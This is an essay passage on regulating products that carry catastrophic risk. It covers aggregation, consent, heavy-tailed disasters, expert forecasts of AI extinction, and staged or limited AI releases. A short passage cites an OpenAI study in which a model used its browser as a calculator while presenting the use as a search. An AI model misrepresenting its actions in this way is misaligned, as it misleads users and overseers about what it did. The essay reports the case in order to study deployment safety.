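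Wu defends partial aggregation by denying that a series of acceptable choices must be acceptable as a whole. You may have a duty to bear one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but nobody has a duty to bear decades of pain, even though decades are made up of seconds. This argument is persuasive about what morality can demand of one person, but it is less helpful to a regulator, who approves all 100 million sales at once and can see the total in advance.

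Research can establish who would bear a risk, whether the risk grows with sales, and how much the product matters to those who need it most. Whether to judge the effect on people by their chances beforehand or by what actually happens to them is a value choice, and so is whether a $50 gain counts at all against a death. When everyone shares a danger, though, some adding up of individual risks seems unavoidable, because no one person's risk is large enough to justify stopping a release. A regulator who adds up tiny risks needs a good reason not to add up small gains too.

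### Risking everyone without asking

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI companies are taking a risk that nobody has agreed to. His *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. He thinks three main differences call for more restraint from Altman: there is no reliable estimate of the chance that a new model leads to disaster, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

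The taxi jump would be a terrible deal even if consent did not matter, since a 1 percent risk of death is equivalent to each passenger losing about $100,000 at the value of life used in the standard example. A new AI model might carry a much smaller risk. Häggström considers a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, or 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because he distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. For an individual, the same risk is equivalent to losing $10, which many users might gladly accept.

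Häggström uses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term *Faust parameter* for the highest chance of human extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson's figure is 2 percent, because he hopes AI will save us from other dangers. Häggström does not give his, but he puts the current risk in the double digits, and he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before release. He also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time, because at 2 percent each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

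His estimate of the current risk is a personal judgment, and much of his case depends on it. If he is right, almost everyone would refuse the risk for selfish reasons, so a separate argument about consent adds little. Consent matters more if the risk is small enough for users to welcome the product while everyone else gets nothing from it.

Patients can refuse a medical treatment, but Häggström, citing Sven Ove Hansson, doubts that this rule can extend to large engineering projects. If everyone had a veto, any one of the 7.9 billion non-users in the standard example could stop the product, and a single objector could have stopped most earlier technologies. Under any weaker rule, some people have no way to opt out. Häggström would settle for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

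An election is a reasonable way for a country to accept a risk to itself, but Americans are only about 4 percent of the people an American product might kill. Compensation could do more when the risk is small. A yearly charge of $10 on each user could pay to protect non-users in other ways, such as watching for new epidemics. If that lowered everyone's risk of death by at least 1 in 80 million, non-users would be no worse off. They still would not have consented, but they would have much less reason to object.

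### Sharing risk fairly and avoiding catastrophe

Cost-benefit analysis counts a million deaths in one event the same as a million separate deaths. The strict Dutch limit for hazardous plants has a slope of −2, which in effect makes each death in a million-death event count a million times as much as a death on its own.

Regulators might want both to avoid large disasters and to spread risk fairly, so that nobody bears much more of it than anyone else. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that these aims can conflict. Take two people, Ann and Ben, and four policies that each cause one death on average.

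| Policy | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice Ann | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Separate risks | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Shared fate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Draw lots | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Someone who cares about fairness will prefer separate risks to sacrificing Ann. Count one death as a loss of 1 and two deaths as a loss of x. Sacrificing Ann then costs 1, and separate risks cost

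½ × 1 + ¼ × x,

which is below 1 only if x is below 2. So two deaths together have to count as less than twice as bad as one. But shared fate costs ½ × x, which is then also below 1. A person who started out wanting fairness ends up preferring a gamble that may kill both people to one that is sure to kill only one.

The proof assumes that nothing matters except how many people die. On that assumption, drawing lots is no better than sacrificing Ann, although it is fairer and never kills both. A regulator can avoid the conflict by considering fairness separately from the death toll. In the standard example the two aims do not conflict, because each person's risk is 1 in 80 million whether the deaths happen together or one by one.

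### What people say about large accidents

Regulators sometimes justify extra weight on large accidents by saying that the public dreads them. Experiments give this claim little support. In a 1995 study, the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked people about safety on the London Underground, where one accident can kill many passengers. Most did not think 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. They still valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50 percent more than preventing one on the roads, mainly because passengers have less control over the danger.

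In experiments that Christoph Rheinberger reported in 2010, ordinary people and hazard experts judged options with 1 to 100 possible deaths. Neither group showed an aversion to the larger accidents. In 2017 he and Nicolas Treich reviewed the research and found more evidence against a special aversion to catastrophes than for it.

Wording can also reverse people's answers. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72 percent of respondents preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When they described the same choice to another group in terms of deaths, 78 percent took the gamble, which had a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die.

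These studies involved hundreds of deaths at most, and people might feel differently about a million. But they undermine the claim that steep limits simply follow public opinion. The Underground study also suggests that apparent dread of large accidents may be resentment of dangers people cannot control.

### Damage beyond the deaths

Some parents of small children take separate flights. This roughly doubles the chance that at least one of them will die in a crash, but makes it far less likely that the children will lose both. The parents want someone to be left to bring up the children, and they can want this without thinking that a death is worse because another happens at the same moment.

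A society can have the same reason to fear a single large disaster. About 60 million people die each year, so another million deaths spread around the world would raise the total by less than 2 percent, and most institutions would keep working. If the million were the whole population of one city, the city would be gone. A larger disaster might leave too few people to run power stations or distribute food, and many survivors could die too.

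An analyst can include such a collapse directly in the expected loss. Suppose the standard catastrophe had a 1 in 100 chance of setting off a collapse that killed another 100 million people. The expected loss would double to $2 billion a year, still below the $5 billion benefit. If the chance were 1 in 20, the expected loss would be $6 billion, and a regulator who followed expected value would withhold the product.

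Recovery also depends on outsiders. When an earthquake destroys a city, other places send food, doctors and builders. A disaster that strikes everywhere at once leaves nobody to send them, and it may wipe out skills or seed stocks that the survivors need. This is a reason to give extra weight to disasters that spread widely, but not to every accident with a high death toll.

Historians could help settle how much weight these effects deserve. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, and European societies eventually recovered, so huge losses do not always bring collapse. A regulator who has already counted the further damage and still wants to give extra weight to deaths that happen together is making a value choice, and it is hard to see a good reason for it, since each victim loses as much as they would if they had died separately.

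### The loss of everyone

In 1984 Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter of an American group thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was bigger than the step from zero to 80. Among people told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future, about three-quarters thought so.

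Häggström cites a cautious estimate by Bostrom that 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. If they are counted, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but calls it "an impractical detour", since people alive today already have enough reason not to want AI to kill them.

The estimate of 10 quadrillion also assumes that humanity will survive for a very long time if it avoids this catastrophe. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20 percent a century, humanity could expect to last only about four more centuries after surviving this one. So anyone who thinks the risk is high now must also expect it to fall sharply if they claim that the future is vast.

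The appeal to future generations also depends on adding up small benefits across many people. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that efforts to protect the far future typically give each individual only a very weak claim, whether we judge ex ante or ex post. A contractualist who will not let 100 million small gains outweigh a death cannot easily appeal to trillions of tiny improvements in future people's prospects. And if humanity dies out, the people who would have come later have no complaint, because they never exist.

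The risk of extinction can matter in the standard example even to someone who counts only people alive now. If one in every 8,000 such catastrophes killed everyone, the expected number of deaths would double. Scientists may be able to judge whether a product could cause extinction, for example by creating a disease that spreads worldwide, but they cannot tell a regulator whether it is good in itself that more people come to exist. Depending on the answer, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as 8,000 deaths, which a very valuable product might justify, or as 10 billion.

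## When the chance and size of the worst case cannot be estimated

Unlike in the standard example, a regulator judging a new kind of product may not know how large the worst disaster could be or how likely it is. Sometimes this hardly affects the decision, but in other cases the decision depends entirely on the regulator's guess about the worst case.

### Why the assumed maximum matters

Suppose every accident with a product kills at least one person, and the chance that it kills more than x people is x⁻ᵃ. The larger a is, the rarer large accidents are. If a is 2, accidents 100 times as deadly are 10,000 times rarer. If a is 0.5, they are only 10 times rarer, so they add 10 times as much to the average death toll as the smaller accidents do.

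If no accident can kill more than M people, the average death toll is 2 − 1/M when a is 2, and 2√M − 1 when a is 0.5.

| | a = 2 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 100 deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of more than 1 million deaths | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average deaths, maximum of 1 million | 2 | 2,000 |
| Average deaths, maximum of 8 billion | 2 | 179,000 |

When a is 1 or less, meaning a slope of −1 or shallower on a frequency-number chart, the average number of deaths per accident keeps growing as the analyst raises the maximum. When a is 0.5, raising the maximum from a million people to everyone alive makes the average about 90 times larger. At $10 million per death, a product worth $5 billion a year could break even with one accident every four years under the lower maximum, but only one every 360 years under the higher. When a is 2, the choice of maximum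 has little effect on the average.

Past accidents are a poor guide to how bad an accident can be. When a is 0.5, half of all accidents kill four people or fewer, and the worst of 100 accidents typically kills about 20,000. An analyst who assumed that no accident could kill more than 20,000 people would calculate an average of fewer than 300 deaths, when the true average might be 179,000.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

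That calculation simply assumed a heavy tail. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how one can arise from ordinary learning. He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries. His argument runs as follows:

1. Future consumption depends on a growth rate that varies around a known average, but nobody knows how widely it varies.
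2. People estimate this spread from a limited number of observations, which can make a huge spread look unlikely but cannot rule it out.
3. To predict the future, people average over every spread that is still possible. This gives extreme outcomes much more probability than any single bell curve would.
4. People are strongly averse to loss. As consumption approaches zero, an extra unit becomes more valuable without limit.
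5. Far out in the tail, the value of that unit rises faster than the probability falls, so its expected value is infinite.

The third step has a large effect even in simple cases. If results follow a bell curve and the spread is known, the chance of a result six standard deviations below average is about 1 in a billion. If people have to estimate the spread from ten observations, with no prior view of its size, the chance is about 1 in 15,000. More observations narrow the gap, but no finite number of them eliminates it.

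Weitzman did not think anyone should pay an infinite amount, so he assumed that consumption cannot fall below some minimum, which he tied to the value of a statistical life. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, and γ, the measure in Jones's model of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 2, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If the value is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 0.1 percent, and an extra unit of consumption in the worst case is worth 100 times as much as with the 1 percent minimum. The amount to pay is then finite, but it depends on a number that nobody knows how to choose.

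A later model shows how much this choice can matter. Two economists calculated the share of consumption worth giving up every year to prevent all warming, according to *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of research on extreme events (Conte and Kelly, 2021). The share was 10 percent if consumption could not fall below 0.5 percent of its current level, and 99 percent if it could fall to a ten-millionth.

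Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, notes that the minimum amounts to a price for civilization. It isn't obvious whether that price is the total value of all the lives or something more. He argues that economists who advise governments have a duty to report this kind of uncertainty and not leave out catastrophes because they are hard to model.

### Which objections succeed

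The economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but doubted that its conditions hold in practice. In Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, he objects that Weitzman's assumption about loss has absurd results. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption. A society that followed the assumption would pay $10 trillion to deflect it even if the chance of a collision were one in a number with a million zeros. Real societies, however, accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them costs too much.

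Nordhaus also argues that a heavy tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. In his simplified version of the theorem, that happens only if γ is larger than one plus the tail exponent. He estimated the exponent from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls in output of more than 50 percent over a decade were fairly common, at 1.1 percent of the cases, but the frequency of larger falls dropped quickly enough with size to give an exponent between 3.7 and 4.5. Even with an exponent of 3, the expected loss would be infinite only if γ were above 4, which he considers higher than normally observed.

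This evidence is weaker than it looks. A country whose economy collapses can still get food, loans and trade from its neighbors, but a worldwide collapse would leave nobody to provide them. The estimated exponent also falls to about 2.4 for the worst declines, and the most extreme of those all come from Liberia.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the criticisms into three groups. Some economists had argued that the theorem is irrelevant to policy. They reasoned that if people can save an amount guaranteed to be there in the future, nobody will end up with nothing, so it makes sense to save a limited amount. Millner replies that climate policy offers no such guarantee. Cutting emissions makes disaster less likely, but the expected loss can still be infinite if the tail remains heavy enough.

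Others had argued that physics limits how warm the Earth can get by any given date. Millner agrees that such a limit may exist, but argues that consumption could fall to zero well before temperatures reach it. He notes that in some standard models, people still consume goods at average temperatures high enough to boil blood.

Millner thinks the objection to the assumption about loss succeeds. If a total collapse is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite even with a heavy tail, and for plausible values it isn't very sensitive to the worst outcomes. Someone still has to decide how bad a collapse would be. Surveys may not settle this, because a few extremely cautious people can dominate the total when preferences are added up. Millner shows that a catastrophe can then count as infinitely bad for society even when it is only finitely bad for each person.

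### What is left for a product with a modest benefit

Weitzman makes an exception where something limits the damage, so the theorem does not show that regulators should refuse every product with a conceivable link to disaster. A faulty car can kill only the people in and around it, and a burst dam can flood only the valley below, so an analyst can set a maximum for the harm from either. For a product that could start an epidemic, the only maximum an analyst can be certain of is the death of everyone alive.

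The standard product's benefit has an obvious limit. If the harm has none, a calculation that favors release may do so only because of the maximum harm the analyst assumed. The analyst can reasonably ask the maker what would stop an accident from growing and, if there is no good answer, repeat the calculation with several maximums. This is less demanding than proof of safety, because the maker only has to show why the harm would stay limited.

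Nordhaus adds that policy should depend only on losses it can change. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much a government spends on deflecting smaller ones. Similarly, withholding a product does little good if a rival's product would cause the same disaster anyway. If the product could prevent catastrophes, as a vaccine might, the losses from withholding it also have a heavy tail.

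### What records of past disasters show

Some harms are heavy-tailed even though their physical cause is not. Conte and Kelly note that the most intense hurricane on record beat the previous record for low pressure by only about 1 percent. Damage varies far more because it also depends on what the storm hits. Under the bell curve that best fits US hurricane damage, a storm has a 1 percent chance of costing more than $31.1 billion, but three of the 71 most recent storms in the data cost more than that.

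The best evidence on mass death comes from epidemics. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.6, low enough for the average to be infinite if there were no limit on deaths. When they capped deaths at the world's population, they estimated an average of 7 million. But the exponent is very uncertain. Given their standard error, it could plausibly be above 1, in which case the average would be finite even without a cap.

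Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a different curve, a log-normal distribution, to the same 72 epidemics. This curve always has a finite average, and it matched the data equally well. 72 epidemics simulated from it looked just like the real ones.

This dispute matters less for decisions than one might expect. Corral's curve has the supposedly milder tail, yet it gives the higher average, about 25 million deaths per epidemic, or about 14 million if no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. On either view, most of the expected deaths come from a few enormous epidemics, and an analyst who leaves them out will badly underestimate the danger.

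The frequency of such epidemics is also disputed. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, before modern vaccines and drugs could distort the pattern. They measured deaths per year as a share of the world's population and found a tail exponent of 0.71. If new epidemics keep appearing at the recent rate, they expect one as intense as the 1918 influenza about every 880 years and one as intense as COVID-19 about every 129 years. These figures come from the *Correction for Marani et al.* (2023), which more than doubled the original estimates of 400 and 59 years.

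In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023), Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated outbreaks on a computer instead of relying only on the historical record. They put the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent, or one every 33 to 50 years. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because much of the model is a trade secret. The two groups define severity differently, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about three or four for a kind of disaster that had just happened. An error of that size would not change the decision in the standard example, where the chance is one-fifth of the break-even level. Most new products have no comparable record, so estimates for them could easily be further off.

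### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The chance of an AI catastrophe cannot be estimated from past ones, so researchers have asked AI experts for their judgment. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, 2,778 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent and the average was 14 percent.

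In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. In a later project by the institute, people worried about AI spent eight weeks debating skeptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' stayed at about 0.1 percent.

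Small changes in a question can affect people's estimates more than expertise does. The institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and their median answer was 2 percent. The median was 1 in 30 million in another group, which answered on a scale that listed rare events for comparison, such as being killed by lightning. People who have never thought about such small numbers may just be picking a low percentage.

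Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or so, often with answers that were far from certain. Their record shows skill, but it is little evidence of whether they can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 unrelated events a 1 in 10,000 chance each, and none of them happens. That would usually happen if the forecaster is right, but it would also happen 37 percent of the time if the true chance of each event were 1 in 1,000. The usual scoring rule barely helps, because the two forecasts' scores would differ by less than a millionth of a point for each event that didn't happen.

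The institute has checked some of the tournament's shorter-term predictions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. This is some reason to distrust their low estimates of the chance of extinction, but someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it will kill everyone. Across all the questions checked so far, the people most worried about AI were not clearly more or less accurate than the others.

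These forecasts are also hard for a company to apply to a single release, because they cover all AI over decades. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year and the experts' about 1 in 2,600. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, a product worth $5 billion a year would fail the expected-value test if it added more than about 1/800 of the superforecasters' total risk, or 1/6,000 of the experts'. None of these surveys covered how much risk a single release would add, and that number matters more to the company's decision than the disagreement between the two groups.

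### Deciding when the range is wide

Suppose no one can estimate the standard product's yearly chance of killing a million people more precisely than between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the method.

| Method | Chance at which the verdict changes | Verdict across the range |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing each person's prospects, if the victims could be anyone in the world | 1 in 25 | Release |
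| Expected value | 1 in 2,000 | Depends on the true chance |
| Extra weight on bad outcomes, at Buchak's limit | About 1 in 5,200 | Depends on the true chance |
| HSE's limit for one site, extended to a million deaths | 1 in 100 million | Withhold |
| Maximin | Any chance at all | Withhold |

Better estimates would matter a great deal to a regulator who follows expected value, but they would make no difference to one who uses maximin or HSE's extended limit, or who compares individual prospects.

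That regulator has to be careful about averaging. If two estimates seem equally believable, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, their ordinary average is about 1 in 200, so the regulator should withhold the product. Some forecasters prefer the *geometric mean*, the square root of the two chances multiplied together, because it stops one extreme answer from dominating. In this case it is about 1 in 3,200, which would favor release. The geometric mean may be a sensible way to summarize a crowd of experts, some of whom answer carelessly. But someone who thinks there is an even chance that the higher figure is right should use the ordinary average, because on that belief the risk this year is about 1 in 200.

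Break-even reasoning avoids some of this difficulty, because the regulator only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 1 in 2,000. Experience with similar products is sometimes enough to judge this. If 300 of them had each been on sale for 20 years without a disaster, together they would provide 6,000 years of evidence, which a single product could never do. A good understanding of how the product could fail may also be enough. The regulator may have neither for a new kind of AI model, and cannot tell from a developer's rating of the risk as "low" whether the chance is above or below 1 in 2,000.

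Even then, the regulator can compare the two possible mistakes. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, withholding the product gives up an average net benefit of about $4.9 billion a year. If it is 1 in 100, releasing the product causes an average net loss of $95 billion a year. Release is the better choice only if the regulator is at least 95 percent sure that the chance is 1 in 100,000. If research could show that the chance was no worse than 1 in 1,000, the regulator would need to be only slightly more than half sure of the lower figure.

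## Releasing in stages and keeping the power to withdraw

A regulator who doesn't know the odds of a catastrophe can usually wait for research, let a small group try the product, or restrict it to certain users, instead of approving it for everyone or banning it. Suppose a new drug has an unsuspected side effect that kills 1 in 1,000 people who take it. If 100 million people start taking it at once, about 100,000 will die. If 30,000 people try it first, about 30 will die, and the regulator can then stop the release.

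### The value of waiting

A landowner who waits to build on wild land can still build later, whereas building destroys the wilderness permanently. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that this gives waiting an extra benefit if people will learn more about the land's value. Economists call this benefit *option value*, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

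The same reasoning applies to a release decision. Suppose the standard product's yearly chance of catastrophe is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, and the regulator is 80 percent sure of the lower figure. On average, the product brings a net benefit of $4.9 billion a year if the lower figure is right and a net loss of $5 billion a year if the higher one is. Weighted by the regulator's beliefs, the expected gain is $2.9 billion a year. Suppose also that a year of research would show which figure is right, and that people would use the product for ten more years after that. The table leaves out discounting.

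| Plan | First year | Next ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | $2.9 billion | $29.2 billion | $32.1 billion |
| Wait for the research, then release only if the risk is low | $0 | $39.2 billion | $39.2 billion |
| Wait a year without any research, then release | $0 | $29.2 billion | $29.2 billion |
| Release now, withdraw if the research finds a high risk | $2.9 billion | $39.2 billion | $42.1 billion |

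Waiting costs $2.9 billion in lost benefits, but there is a 20 percent chance that the research will prevent losses of $5 billion a year for ten years, a saving of $10 billion on average. Waiting is therefore about $7.1 billion better than an irreversible release. Releasing now is better if no research is under way or if the maker can withdraw the product later. It is also better if people would use the product for only two more years, because the research would then save only $2 billion on average.

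Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversible actions can still be right. Option value in their sense, here the $10 billion, is never negative, but it may be smaller than the cost of delay. OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that an analyst who has already compared all the plans, as in the table, should not count option value again as a separate benefit.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators should pay for such options when they know little about an irreversible harm, but he warns that any choice may cause irreversible harm. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* points out that governments rarely repeal regulations, so a delay can last longer than planned. A company also has less reason to wait than society does, because it may lose the market to a rival while everyone shares the benefit of the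 extra safety.

### Slow adoption of a dangerous technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology such as AI as it spreads through the economy. In the model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some industries that use it cannot switch back and so continue to do damage. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one lowers the estimated chance of it.

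In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of ever causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology could not then switch back, and the damage would be one to five times the value of what they produce. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent, the best plan takes about 40 years to introduce it everywhere. By then, if nothing has gone wrong, the chance that a disaster will ever happen has dropped to about 3 percent.

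If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, the best plan takes almost 60 years. The plan is this slow, despite the appeal of having a better technology sooner, because in the model a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster, and its future benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them.

Companies adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. They may also start in the most dangerous industries, because using it there can be very profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in those industries until the risk looks small.

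They urge caution about these results, which depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology. The figures of 40 and 60 years also depend on inputs that nobody has measured.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the advice can reverse if people find out about harm only by using the technology. Suppose full use for one period brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology turns out to be harmful, also causes damage of 3. Someone who considers only that period should use it if the chance of harm is below 1 in 3. Suppose also that a second period counts equally and that full use in the first would reveal any harm. If society can withdraw the technology, trying it is worthwhile up to a 1 in 2 chance of harm, because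 society can keep using the technology in the second period if it proves safe and withdraw it if it doesn't.

If society can't withdraw the technology, it may be best to start with limited use. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering the harm equals the level of use as a share of full use. At a 30 percent chance of harm, someone who can't learn from use would adopt the technology fully, but someone who can learn does best to start at about 58 percent of full use. At a 36 percent chance, someone who can't learn from use would not adopt it at all, but someone who can learn does best to start at about 44 percent.

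How much can be learned before release depends on the product. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast. Only drilling can show how much oil is there, but biologists can study beforehand what the drilling might destroy. Similarly, chemists can measure how slowly a new chemical breaks down before anyone sells it. It is much harder to predict in a laboratory how chatbots will change the way millions of students learn.

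Even when people can learn about a product only by using it, limited use may be enough. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, finds that greater uncertainty makes postponing a full rollout more valuable but can also make a small pilot more valuable.

### Testing on a limited group

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) ask who should decide the size of such a pilot. Their model has two periods, one developer and a population of identical households. The developer can first release an AI product to a limited group. The larger the group, the better the chance of learning how harmful the product is. The developer then releases it to everyone or withdraws it.

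A developer who ignores most of the harm to other people tests on too large a group and later releases some products that do more harm than good. Making the developer pay for the damage would solve this if everyone agreed about the risk. But a developer who believes the product is harmless expects to pay nothing, so the threat of liability doesn't make them more cautious. The regulator could charge optimistic developers more in advance, but they would then pretend to be worried to avoid the higher charge.

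In the model, the best policy is to limit the number of users directly. If uncertainty about the harm is low, the regulator approves the product immediately. Otherwise, the regulator sets the size of the test group and uses the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the product.

In the model, withdrawing the product ends the harm. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but if someone in the test group uses the product to start an epidemic, withdrawing it will not stop the disease.

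### What a small trial can reveal

The size of a useful trial depends on how rare the harm is. If each use independently has a chance p of causing harm, the chance that n uses cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rare harm, this falls to 5 percent when n × p is about 3. After n uses without harm, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that

rate of harm < 3/n.

At 95% confidence, 300 harmless uses rule out a rate of harm above 1 in 100, but it takes about 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

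Drug researchers often use the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how carefully a trial looked for harm and how long it followed the patients, since a one-year trial cannot detect a cancer that takes twenty years to develop.

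AI models get so much use that even a huge test can miss important failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested new models by having them respond to real past conversations. They warn that a test of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10 percent, but a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures.

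A test can also differ from real use enough to make its predictions wrong. One of OpenAI's models sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The test predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Developers can learn more from a small test by estimating risks that it rarely reveals directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused. They then used the riskiest questions in the test to predict how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten.

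The 3/n rule fails when the uses are not independent. Suppose a million cars run the same software, and a fault in it will disable all their brakes on a certain date. If 30,000 of them drive safely until the day before, their record is no better evidence than one car's. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) similarly point out that researchers can estimate a health risk from many cases, but a change in the global climate is a unique event.

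The rule also helps little if any single user could set off the standard catastrophe, because each user would add a yearly chance of only 1 in a trillion. A one-year trial with 30,000 users could rule out only rates at least 100 million times higher.

Such a trial might still reveal warning signs, for example if a tester got an AI model to give working instructions for making a virus. But it should take place where a mistake can't cause the disaster itself. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) applies the same idea to machines that learn by trial and error. A self-driving car can't make up for a deadly crash by driving better afterward, so Plaut designs a method that experiments only when an error is guaranteed not to be catastrophic.

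### Fewer users or safer users

A limited release can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything from it, but only if it reduces the danger more than the benefit. Suppose the standard product's yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and that the danger grows in proportion to the number of users. Full release then brings $5 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected losses each year, a net loss of $5 billion.

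Each user gains $50 but adds $100 to the expected loss. Halving the number of users only halves the net loss, so the best number of users is zero. At the original risk of 1 in 10,000, each user adds only $10 to the expected loss, so the best number is everyone. When all users are alike, and benefit and risk both grow with their number, there is no reason to release to only some of them, which is why the developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model releases the product to everyone or no one after the test.

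Vetting can change the result by selecting users who are less dangerous than average. Suppose the maker admits one million people, each a hundred times less likely than the average user to cause the catastrophe.

| Who gets the product | Yearly benefit | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million users | $5 billion | $10 billion | −$5 billion |
| 1 million ordinary users | $50 million | $100 million | −$50 million |
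| 1 million vetted users | $50 million | $1 million | +$49 million |

Leaving aside the cost of vetting, the vetted users would only have to be more than twice as safe as average for the release to be worthwhile. The benefit is 1 percent of what a safe product would bring to everyone, but it could be much larger if the maker chose people who especially needed the product. For example, a million medical researchers who each gained $1,000 would gain $1 billion in total.

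Limiting the number of users doesn't help if the danger is the same with few users as with many. For example, thieves might steal an AI model from its developer even if it had only a few customers. If the yearly chance of catastrophe stayed at 1 in 1,000, releasing the product to the million vetted users would bring $50 million in benefits but an expected loss of $10 billion.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *If a little is good is more better*, argues that something can be good when a few people do it and bad when many do. This is a response to a common argument for publishing AI models, that teachers and textbooks already spread dangerous knowledge about biology, so anyone who objects to a model that teaches it should object to textbooks too.

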